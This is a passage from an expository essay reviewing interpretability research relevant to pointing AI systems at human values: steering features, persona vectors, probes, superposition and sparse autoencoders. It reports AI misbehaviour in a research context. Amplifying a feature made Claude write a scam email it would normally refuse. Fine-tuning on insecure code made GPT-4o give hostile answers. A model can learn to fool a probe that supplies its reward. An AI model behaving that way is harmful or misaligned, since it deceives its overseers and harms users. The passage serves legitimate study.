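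The researchers examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Three distance measurements predicted the choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network has several goals and that the situation affects which one it follows. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps.

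They found by eye that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network, each a $16\times16$ map, track the cheese. To test what these channels do, they replaced the channels' activations with activations from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry other information.

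Next, they set a single activation in one channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand. The network has 32,768 activations at that stage, but changing this one often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. To measure the effect, they computed the probability $p_i$ of each step on the direct path to a chosen square, and took the geometric mean:

$$\bar p=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

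In $13\times13$ mazes without cheese, the per-step probability of following the path to the target, averaged over all target squares, was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Over a ten-step path, these averages give only a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance, respectively, of taking exactly that path, although the mouse could still arrive by a detour. Squares far from the route to the top right corner were harder to target. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

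This is one of the clearest demonstrations that a located representation can redirect an agent without retraining. But the edit changes where the network represents the cheese, not its tendency to go to cheese. The equivalent in the household robot would be editing its world model so that the dirty dishes appear to be in another room. Wentworth proposed replacing the goal itself, for example by making the mouse seek water. Mini and colleagues also did not show that the network searches through possible routes, so the experiment leaves Wentworth's second assumption open.

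### Features, personas and what they change

Steering has produced more striking results in language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic used sparse autoencoders to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and images. When the researchers held its activation at ten times the normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Amplifying a feature for scam emails led the model to write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

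Neither result shows that the model had acquired a goal. A person trying to protect the bridge would adapt to the situation, perhaps by inspecting cables or raising money, and would try something else if the first attempt failed. A model that brings up the bridge in every conversation may only have a strong tendency to produce words about it. To show that the model had a new goal, researchers would have to block the obvious way to achieve it and see whether the model found another.

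Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, studied dispositions that affect a wide range of answers. They looked for directions that correspond to traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. For each trait, they prompted a model to show it or avoid it, and subtracted the average activations:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations strengthened the trait. The researchers also trained two small open models on various flawed datasets. The further training moved a model along $v$, the more the trait tended to increase, with correlation coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97. Subtracting the vector from a finished model weakened the trait but also harmed its general ability. Adding the vector *during* training worked better. Fitting the data then required less of a shift in that direction, and the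 model showed less of the trait once the researchers removed the vector.

Training can also push a model towards a broad persona by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause by comparing sparse autoencoder features before and after such training. They found a feature associated with toxic characters in fiction and elsewhere. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely reversed the misalignment.

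These results are relevant to the second stage of "alignment by default", in which training selects a concept that the network already has. The insecure code contained no hostile opinions, but this small, narrow dataset activated a broad persona that the model had probably learned from ordinary text. The same mechanism might select a good persona with as little data. But the model could also have fitted the code by learning only to write insecure programs, and the researchers did not choose the broader interpretation. Designers relying on this mechanism would need to know in advance which concept their data will select.

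A persona is closer to an objective than a fondness for bridges is, because it affects choices in many contexts. But the persona experiments mostly measured answers to questions, and a model can answer like a villain without carrying out a villain's plan. A few hundred examples could also reverse the change, which suggests that neither persona was firmly fixed.

### A workspace for concepts, and a probe as a reward

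If language models have something like a goal slot, one place to look for it is among the concepts they keep active while reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studied the representations that a model is ready to put into words. It found them with a new method, the *Jacobian lens*, and called them collectively the *J-space*. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that only a small part of the brain's activity is available for deliberate reasoning and speech.

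The contents of the J-space behave somewhat like shared variables in a program. The model can report them, hold on to them when asked and use them for intermediate reasoning steps that it doesn't write out. In an example from Anthropic, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The J-space causally affects performance on such tasks, although its activity is smaller in magnitude than that of other representations. A designer therefore can't find the most influential concept just by choosing the strongest signal.

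This supports part of Wentworth's picture, since a general-purpose search would need concepts in a form that many other computations can use. But "France" is a topic of the model's reasoning, and the experiments did not establish that the model's goals are stored in the same way. Much of the model's behaviour also does not depend on the J-space. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still spoke fluently, recalled simple facts and interacted normally, but it lost its more complex reasoning abilities. Editing the J-space might therefore change the model's deliberate reasoning without changing its more automatic behaviour.

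Goodfire has tried something closer to value pointing, in which a probe for a learned concept supplies the reward during training. The model may learn to fool the probe, and Goodfire acknowledges that this happens with simple versions of the method. To prevent it, Goodfire trained a model to hallucinate less while the probe read the activations of a frozen copy. Training could change what the model wrote but not the network in which the probe measured the concept. Goodfire reports that the method reduced hallucinations and held up over billions of tokens of training. The probe could still detect hallucinations even in the trained model.

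In this case the located concept does become the training objective, although the trained model may not have adopted it as its own. The model might pursue accuracy, or it might only have learned habits that produce fewer false statements. Goodfire's essay gives few figures. Hallucination is also an unusually convenient target because people can check many of the statements against the facts, whereas they would have no comparable check on a probe for human welfare.

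## How the examples were chosen and what probes measure

A reward from a probe, as in Goodfire's experiment, is only as good as the evidence that the probe detects the right concept. The labels on units for trees, Spider-Man and chess ideas likewise depend on evidence that the units detect those concepts. In each case, researchers chose which units to show, which inputs to show for a unit, and which concepts to test. Each choice can make a network look more human than it is.

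### Fifty units from CLIP

Goh and colleagues selected which CLIP units to display, arranged them by hand into families such as regions and holidays, and chose the kind of picture that best illustrated each one. Their gallery therefore doesn't show how many other units had no clear meaning. The researchers also examined a sample of 50 units, which is more useful for this question. They judged 38 of them interpretable. Another nine were *polysemantic* (they responded to several unrelated things) but had interpretable parts. The researchers could not make sense of the remaining three.

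The share of interpretable units is 38/50, or 76%. The usual 95% interval for a share $\hat p$ in a random sample of $n$ is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.76 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times 0.24}{50}} \approx 0.76\pm 0.12$$

This gives the range of 64% to 88% that Goh and colleagues reported. The range accounts only for chance in which units they sampled. If a stricter judge had accepted 25 of the same 50 units, it would have been 36% to 64%. The researchers judged the units themselves, and they gave no written standard for "interpretable" and no measure of how often two judges would agree. They also surveyed the layer mainly by looking at what activated each unit most, but the unit for East Africa behaves differently at ordinary activation levels.

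The article also used a search program to look for the captions that best matched each emotion unit. The happiness unit's captions mention smiles and laughter, but according to a note, the researchers cherry-picked them from a set of 28. Suppose a search produces 28 captions for a unit unrelated to happiness, and each has a 10% chance of sounding cheerful. The chance that at least one does is $1-0.9^{28}$, or about 95%.

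For value pointing, a designer most needs to know how many human concepts the network represents. Even a perfect sample of units would only estimate how many units have a human label. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) discusses figures of both kinds from *network dissection*, the method for classifiers that Bau and colleagues later adapted to image generators. In the network with the most interpretable units, only about a quarter of the concepts tested matched any unit, while up to 37 units shared the label "airplane".

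Freiesleben also objects that an IoU of only 0.04 counts as a match. If a unit's active area and the concept's area are the same size, and a fraction $x$ of each overlaps, the IoU is $x/(2-x)$, so a score of 0.04 means an overlap of just under 8%. The best examples he found scored about 0.3, an overlap of about 46%. Coarse activation maps explain part of the mismatch, but hardly an overlap as low as 8%. Combinations of units might represent some of the unmatched concepts, and this method would miss them.

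### A unit for songs, or for battles

Choosing a unit fairly does not help if the inputs shown for it are misleading. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. The questions from the website Quora that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. The top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. The network was the same each time, so anyone who looked at only one collection would have given the unit a confident but incomplete label.

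The researchers then showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether the sentences in each set shared a pattern. The annotators did not know whether a set came from the top of a unit's range, the top of a random direction, or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Most activating for one unit | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Most activating for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
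| Random draw | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The patterns were mostly real, since random sets of sentences rarely had them. But random directions produced patterns as often as units did, so finding one is no evidence that the network uses that unit or direction for a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT places similar sentences close together. Going far enough in any direction leads to a cluster of sentences that resemble one another, and the cluster differs between datasets. Unusual sentences also dominate the lists. In the Quora data, the most outlying 1% of sentences accounted for 48% of all top activations, although the illusion persisted without them.

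Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. The researchers divided each collection into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, chance would produce such a trend for 1.7% of word-unit pairs, but 23–30% of pairs showed one. For only about 1.6% of pairs did the word's frequency rise in all four collections or fall in all four. That is far more than chance would produce across four collections, but most of the trends that looked meaningful in one collection did not carry over to the others.

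A designer who finds a direction for honesty in court transcripts should therefore expect it to pick out something else in business emails until tests on several sources show otherwise. It is less clear how far the illusion extends to image networks. Goh and colleagues had the impression that single CLIP units are easier to interpret than random directions, but they gave no count. Network dissection provides some support for this, because units in image classifiers matched labelled concepts less well after the researchers rotated the activations to mix the units together.

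### Pictures made to order

*Feature visualisation* doesn't require choosing a dataset. A program starts from noise and adjusts the pixels until a unit's activation is as high as possible, which produces the dreamlike pictures that illustrate much of this research. The result still depends on choices such as the starting noise and the exact quantity to maximise. Goh and colleagues developed a version that uses example images to steer the picture towards a theme, such as faces or text. This is useful for a unit that responds to both, but a face may then appear partly because the researcher chose that theme.

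The picture that activates a unit most may also look nothing like the pictures that normally activate it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a unit that responds to pictures of random static, but whose most activating input could be a plain grey square.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes these synthetic pictures the same way it processes photographs. They used the last layer of the image classifier InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known class. If the synthetic picture for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.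 For the synthetic pictures, similarity to photographs of the same class was about 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

They also proved a limit on what anyone can infer from such pictures. Take a unit $f$, and any rule $D$ for predicting its activations from the inputs that activate it most and least. There is always another possible unit $f'$ with exactly the same two extreme inputs and values for which

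$$\max_x \big|f'(x)-D(x)\big| \;\geq\; \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}$$

Visualisations of the pictures that activate a unit most and least may not help you predict its activation on an ordinary picture any better than guessing the midpoint every time. For example, two units might have identical visualisations, with a tree producing the highest activation, 1, and a blank picture producing the lowest, 0. An ordinary photograph of an oak might still produce an activation of 0.9 in one unit and 0.1 in the other.

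This rules out a guarantee that visualisations are reliable, but it doesn't show that they usually mislead, because training doesn't produce units at random from everything mathematically possible. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. The range between the extremes remains unsettled, which matters for value pointing because most ordinary situations fall there.

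### When the probe learns the task

Probes avoid hand-picked pictures, but a probe is itself a trained model, so it may succeed because it has learned the task rather than because the network represents the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "dog" might get tag 12 wherever it appears. ELMo can't have learned these assignments, because the researchers made them up afterwards, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

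As in the Hex study, selectivity is the real accuracy minus the control accuracy:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the large one can learn nearly arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's capacity, did not reliably help. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer only because it makes the word easier to identify.

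A probe for fairness might be trained on descriptions of 50 kinds of situation, such as dividing an inheritance or jumping a queue, and match people's verdicts on 90% of new descriptions of the same kinds. If researchers then assigned each kind a random verdict, and a second probe trained on those verdicts scored 84%, most of the first probe's success could come from memorizing which kinds of situation people call unfair. The first probe might be useless for a 51st kind, and a designer would find this out only by testing it on kinds left out of the training data.

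Control tasks are disputed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises tags, which is not much like modelling grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether the probe alone is responsible for learning the random tags, because the network's activations may make them easier to learn. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't measure how much linguistic information the network encodes.

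Researchers still use the idea, however, and now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe might take. McGrath and colleagues used a simple version when they assigned random numbers to chess positions. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation taken from a language model's written reasoning will work when researchers patch it in elsewhere. Early activations work more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

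No control helps with concepts that nobody thought to test, and Freiesleben suspects that most of the concepts useful for prediction are ones people don't use. The examples used to train a probe can also be ambiguous. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the data, a probe trained to detect basketballs may detect the color orange instead.

### Do the striking units matter?

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition, and advise that "one's skepticism should be proportional to the feeling of intuitiveness." Their example is *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's decision. Many methods produced nearly the same map after researchers replaced all of a network's weights with random ones, and a simple edge detector produced something similar. The maps had looked sensible because they traced the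 outlines of objects.

Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating hypotheses that could turn out false. "Tree units are the foundation of how the network sees" is too vague to test. "The network has tree units" is testable but weak, because finding some shows little about their importance. A strong hypothesis would be that switching off tree units reduces accuracy on pictures with trees, in proportion to how specifically each unit responds to trees. It would also be stated alongside a rival, such as that removing a direction spread across many units reduces accuracy more. They praise *GAN Dissection* for testing whether units control what appears in a picture, instead of only reporting a correlation.

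Evidence on whether highly specific units matter is mixed. Several groups have switched off single units in image classifiers, and some found that the more specific ones mattered no more than the others, or even less. One explanation is redundancy. If 37 units respond to aeroplanes, switching off one may have little effect. In other experiments, switching off units reduced accuracy on particular classes but changed overall accuracy little, as with Bau and colleagues' ski resort units.

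In another paper, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, changed the training instead. They measured how strongly a unit prefers one class of picture:

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for the others. A unit that averages 0.9 for oaks and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. The researchers added the average of this index to the training objective, with a weight that could be set to encourage or discourage high scores.

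Penalizing units for preferring particular classes did surprisingly little harm. In one network, accuracy rose by over 2%. In another, the penalty cut the index of this preference by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a change in accuracy of about 2%. Rewarding the preference made every network worse. The penalty seemed to reduce the networks' overall preference for classes, rather than just moving it from single units into directions.

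*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, reports that networks did significantly worse when the penalty applied from the start of training, but not when it began after five passes through the data. Units that prefer a class may therefore help a network start learning, even if it doesn't need them later.

This is compatible with the causal results on tree units, because a trained network can depend on units that a different network would do without. But it weakens the prediction that a capable system must have them. However, Leavitt and Morcos measured preference for the classes in the training task, not for parts such as leaves and wheels, and they left out the final layer, which has to distinguish the classes. A network with little preference for "oak" in its middle layers can therefore still contain many recognisable features.

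### Taking the researcher out of the loop

Some remedies are simple. Blinded labelling, which the BERT and CLIP researchers both used, makes it harder for people to see only what they expect, and random sampling prevents researchers from showing only their favourite examples. But both methods depend on people, and nobody can sort hundreds of images for each of a million features.

In 2023, researchers began to automate the scoring of explanations. In an early version from OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of a unit in GPT-2, then tried to use only that explanation to predict the unit's activations on other text. The score depended on how well the predictions correlated with the real activations, and most explanations scored poorly. This method tests explanations against weak activations as well as strong ones, and it applies the same standard to every unit.

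The score still depends on which texts go into it. Here are invented activations, from 0 to 10, for a unit like BERT's 221, with the explanation "questions about songs":

| Text | Real | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a song's meaning | 9 | 10 |
| Question about a lyric | 8 | 10 |
| Question about a film | 2 | 0 |
| Recipe | 1 | 0 |
| Weather report | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence that begins with a date | 8 | 0 |

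The correlation is 0.99 without the last row and 0.73 with it. Scoring a unit automatically on a single collection of text would miss the same things that a person would miss by reading only that collection. A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the unit as described.

Causal interventions address this last problem. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that they come closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, but that the hypotheses behind them are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. A proper test would need something stable to intervene on, a prediction of the effect, and a clear criterion for failure.

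Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that interventions can create illusions of their own when researchers search for the direction to intervene on, because an edit can change the output through a pathway that is normally inactive. Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition of an illusion was so broad that it would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations. They blamed the cases seen in practice on how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method. So even on their account, the outcome of a causal test depends on how researchers set it up.

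### Concepts in the wrong relation

A network can pass a test for each of several concepts and still relate them to one another in ways people would not. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, test this by adding up a classifier's probabilities for related classes in a hierarchy of human categories. If the classifier gives a picture 40% for rose, 35% for tulip and 25% for apple, the total for flower is 75%, so most of the uncertainty disappears one level up. If the probability is split mainly between rose and apple, moving up to "flower" reduces the uncertainty much less.

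In an image classifier with 100 classes, most mistakes did not follow the human hierarchy. The network seemed to group things by visual properties such as colour instead of by biology or use. The method assumes that when a network confuses two classes, its concepts of them are similar, and the hierarchy is only one version of how people think. When four medical experts used the method to examine a clinical dataset, they also found known faults in the official classification of diseases. The result still matters for value pointing, because a network could recognise kindness, flattery and respect in separate tests and yet represent kindness as so similar to flattery that an optimiser easily shifts from one to the other.

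### Which steps selection weakens

The first of the five steps, that networks represent some human concepts, needs only one well-tested example, so a biased choice of units doesn't undermine it. A biased choice of inputs does, because the example may then have the wrong label. It weakens the second step, that the network's concepts have the same boundaries as human ones, even more, because the most activating inputs show only clear cases of a concept, and a designer needs to know about the borderline ones.

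The third step, convergence, is open to another bias. Researchers who look for curve detectors in each new network will notice when they find them, but they have no list of the features that failed to recur. They could list in advance the features they expect in a new network and count how many are missing. In the fourth step, people test concepts for which they have good labels, which favours trees and chess pieces over human values.

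Selection would also affect the fifth step, because designers who want to locate a target concept will probably try many candidates and keep the best. Suppose they test 1,000 directions, unrelated to each other or to the concept, on 50 yes-or-no cases. Each direction should get about 25 right, but the best will probably get at least 36, or 72%. The designers would discover the mistake by testing that direction on fresh cases, if they had kept some back and could still label them correctly.

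## Units that respond to several unrelated things

A unit can mislead designers even if researchers choose it fairly and test it on a wide range of inputs, because it may have no single meaning. The standard example is a unit in InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and colleagues studied curve detectors. *Zoom In* reports that this unit responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers concluded that it responds to each separately, rather than to a shape that cats and cars share, such as eyes that look a little like headlights. They based this on pictures they generated to activate the unit, which showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

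CLIP also has polysemantic units, some with stranger combinations. One unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues called such concepts "conjoined" because they overlap superficially, here apparently in spelling, but the unit also responds to each concept in other forms. These combinations might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart, or might be an efficient way to store several concepts. Goh and colleagues did not rule out coincidence, since any two concepts can overlap in many ways.

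Suppose a designer mistakes the InceptionV1 unit for a cat detector and rewards a robot for keeping it active. The robot could earn the reward by looking after a cat or by standing in front of a parked car. The designer might think to test for typographic attacks, but nothing about cats would suggest testing the unit on cars. Raising the unit's activation inside the network causes a similar problem, because the change affects every later unit that uses this one, whether for cats or for cars. *Zoom In* adds that if a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships.

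### Five features in two units

In InceptionV1, at least one of these mixtures forms after the network has already separated the concepts. One of its middle layers has a unit that responds only to cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit and instead spreads the car signal over several units that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves units. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

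Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reproduced the effect in networks small enough to analyse completely. The input $x$ lists the strengths of $n$ invented features. Each feature is absent with probability $S$, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze them into $m<n$ numbers, $h$, and then reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

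Each column of $W$ is the direction that represents one feature, $b$ is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of

$$\sum_i I_i\,(x_i-x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

The network had only two numbers in which to store five features, and how it stored them depended on the *sparsity* $S$, the fraction of the time each feature was absent. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

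In a regular pentagon of features, ordered cat, car, tree, boat and letterbox, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If the two stored numbers are units and the cat direction lies along the first, that unit's response to each feature is the cosine of the feature's angle from the cat direction. The response is 1 for cats, 0.31 for cars and letterboxes, and −0.81 for trees and boats. The unit therefore responds positively to three unrelated things, but anyone who looked only at its strongest activations would call it a cat unit.

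To read a feature, the network measures how far the activations extend in that feature's direction. These are the readings for three pictures in which every object present has a strength of 1:

| Reading | Cat alone | Cat and car | Cat and tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| Car | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| Tree | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| Boat | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| Letterbox | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

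When only the cat is present, a threshold of 0.31 removes the false readings for cars and letterboxes. Trained networks do something similar by making the constants in $b$ slightly negative. With the cat and the car, the threshold leaves the right two features, but their readings are too high. With the cat and the tree, only the car's reading is above the threshold, so the network wrongly detects a car and misses the cat and the tree.

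Sparsity makes such errors rare. If each feature independently appears in 5% of pictures, about 90% of the pictures that contain any feature contain only one. If each appears in half of the pictures, 84% of those that contain any feature contain at least two, and the scheme usually gets something wrong.

The switch to shared storage is abrupt. Take the smallest case, with two equally important features and one number to store them in, and let $p=1-S$ be the probability that each feature is present. The network can store one feature perfectly and always guess the average for the other. Or it can store one as positive values and the other as negative values, which goes wrong only when both are present. The expected errors are

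$$L_{\text{one}}=\frac{p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{4},\qquad L_{\text{both}}=\frac{p^2}{3}$$

Storing both features is better whenever $p$ is below 4/7. As $p$ rises past that value, the better choice jumps from storing both at full strength to ignoring one completely. At $p=0.1$, storing both reduces the error by a factor of about nine. Elhage and colleagues found the same kind of jump when they trained networks with different levels of sparsity and importance, and they compared it to a phase change in physics.

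The mistake about the cat and the tree is rare, but it still matters for value pointing. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to store features in opposite directions if they never occur together, and at right angles if they often do. Interference is therefore worst for combinations missing from the training data, and an optimiser that searches for an extreme reading may well produce them.

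A network can also leave a feature out entirely. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which studies the same model with equally important features, describes *partial* superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions but still omits some. A target concept that rarely helps with the training task could be among the omitted features.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes some evidence from language models. In one small model, the units researchers examined each responded to an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns. Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found many polysemantic units in several other models, but probes that combined a few of these units could recover individual concepts cleanly.

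### Confused concepts or the wrong place to look?

In his 2021 review, McDougall considered the argument that the cat-and-car unit is evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, and did not find it strong. The argument is that people regard cats and cars as obviously different, so a network that groups them together does not seem to have converged on human concepts. McDougall suggested that a network with too many features to represent might combine some of them, and that a larger network could separate them. He also suggested that single units might be the wrong place to look. If so, polysemantic units make the hypothesis harder to test without making it less likely to be true.

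The toy model supports the second suggestion. Its units mix five features, but anyone who knows the five directions can tell the features apart whenever they occur alone. InceptionV1's car detector also supports it, since the network represented cars separately one layer before the mixture.

However, the mixing can also cause errors in the network itself. In the pentagon, a cat and a tree together produce exactly the same two activations as a car alone at a strength of 0.62. Neither a later layer nor a researcher could distinguish the two cases from those activations. So even if a network represents concepts as separate directions, an unusual combination of concepts can still be mistaken for a different one.

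Some polysemantic units do not involve superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network with one unit that is either on or off. There are four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the unit turns on only for A, the network predicts A's word perfectly but has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, is $\tfrac34\ln 3\approx0.82$. If the unit turns on for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two words, and its loss is $\ln 2\approx0.69$. Training therefore favours the mixed unit, and the network cannot distinguish A from B.

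Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but individual units were still polysemantic. Researchers therefore can't tell from a polysemantic unit alone whether the network has separate concepts, and have to look for the separate directions.

### Learning a dictionary of features

In the toy model, the researchers knew the features because they had invented them. Nobody has such a list for a real network. A sparse autoencoder tries to learn one, called a *dictionary*, from the network's activations alone, without any labels. It approximates a list of activations $x$ as

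$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a learned direction of length 1 and $f_i(x)\geq0$ is the strength of that feature. There are usually many more features than units. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

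The penalty is necessary because a long list of directions can be combined in many ways to produce the same activations. In the pentagon, a cat produces the activations (1, 0). An autoencoder that has learned the five directions could reconstruct these activations as the cat direction with a strength of 1, or as the car and letterbox directions with a strength of 1.62 each. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second has a total strength of 3.24, so the penalty favours the cat. The method therefore relies on the assumption that the right description uses few features at once. It would also describe a cat and a tree together as a car at low strength.

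Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a small language model with a single layer of 512 units. One unit responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on 8 billion sets of activations and focused on one with 4,096 features. Its features included one for Arabic script, one for Hebrew, and several for base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits.

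They compared the features with the model's own units in several ways, including these two:

| Test | Features | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at judging, from a written explanation, which words a feature or unit promotes (chance is 50%) | 74% | 58% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in a second model | 0.72 | 0.46 |

The second model differed from the first only in its random starting values, so the correlations are evidence of convergence only in a very narrow sense. There was also a little evidence of broader convergence, since the features included ones for Australia, Canada and Africa, which resemble CLIP's region units even though this model had learned only from text. But the researchers found no features clearly like CLIP's emotion units.

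The features also affected the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues held a feature at a high value, the model generated text that matched the feature's label. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature, because the autoencoder learns only from the activations, not from what later parts of the model do with them.

The dictionary was incomplete, however. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the layer's activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. An autoencoder with 131,072 features raised this to 94.5%. Features also matched their labels less well when weakly active, so some may still have been polysemantic at those levels.

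*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also reports features that are more interpretable than those from comparable methods. It links the method to *enumerative safety*, the goal of listing all of a model's features and using the list to guarantee that the model will not do something dangerous, such as deceive people. By 2024, when Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, there was considerable support for the view that single units had been the wrong place to look for concepts.

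### Similar scores from random networks

Later results made it less clear what the dictionaries show. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of sparse autoencoders. In one of these studies, Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with randomised weights. In several settings, the features scored about as well for interpretability as features from trained models. A randomised model has learned nothing about language, so a high average score doesn't show that the features reflect anything a model has learned.

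Bricken and colleagues tried a similar control in 2023 and seemed to get the opposite result. After they shuffled their model's weights, many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single word, such as "file", and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. The two results may be compatible. A feature for the word "file" is very easy to explain, so it could score as well as a feature for an abstract topic, and an average score would not distinguish them. Researchers therefore need to compare the same feature in trained and random models, and test its effect on the output, to support the first of the five steps, that the network represents a human concept.

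### Dictionaries of different sizes

The features also depend on how many of them the autoencoder can learn. In Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary, with 512 features, one feature covered all base64 text. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three base64 features. One responded more to letters, another responded more to digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text, a distinction the researchers had not expected. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features, and an even larger dictionary had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

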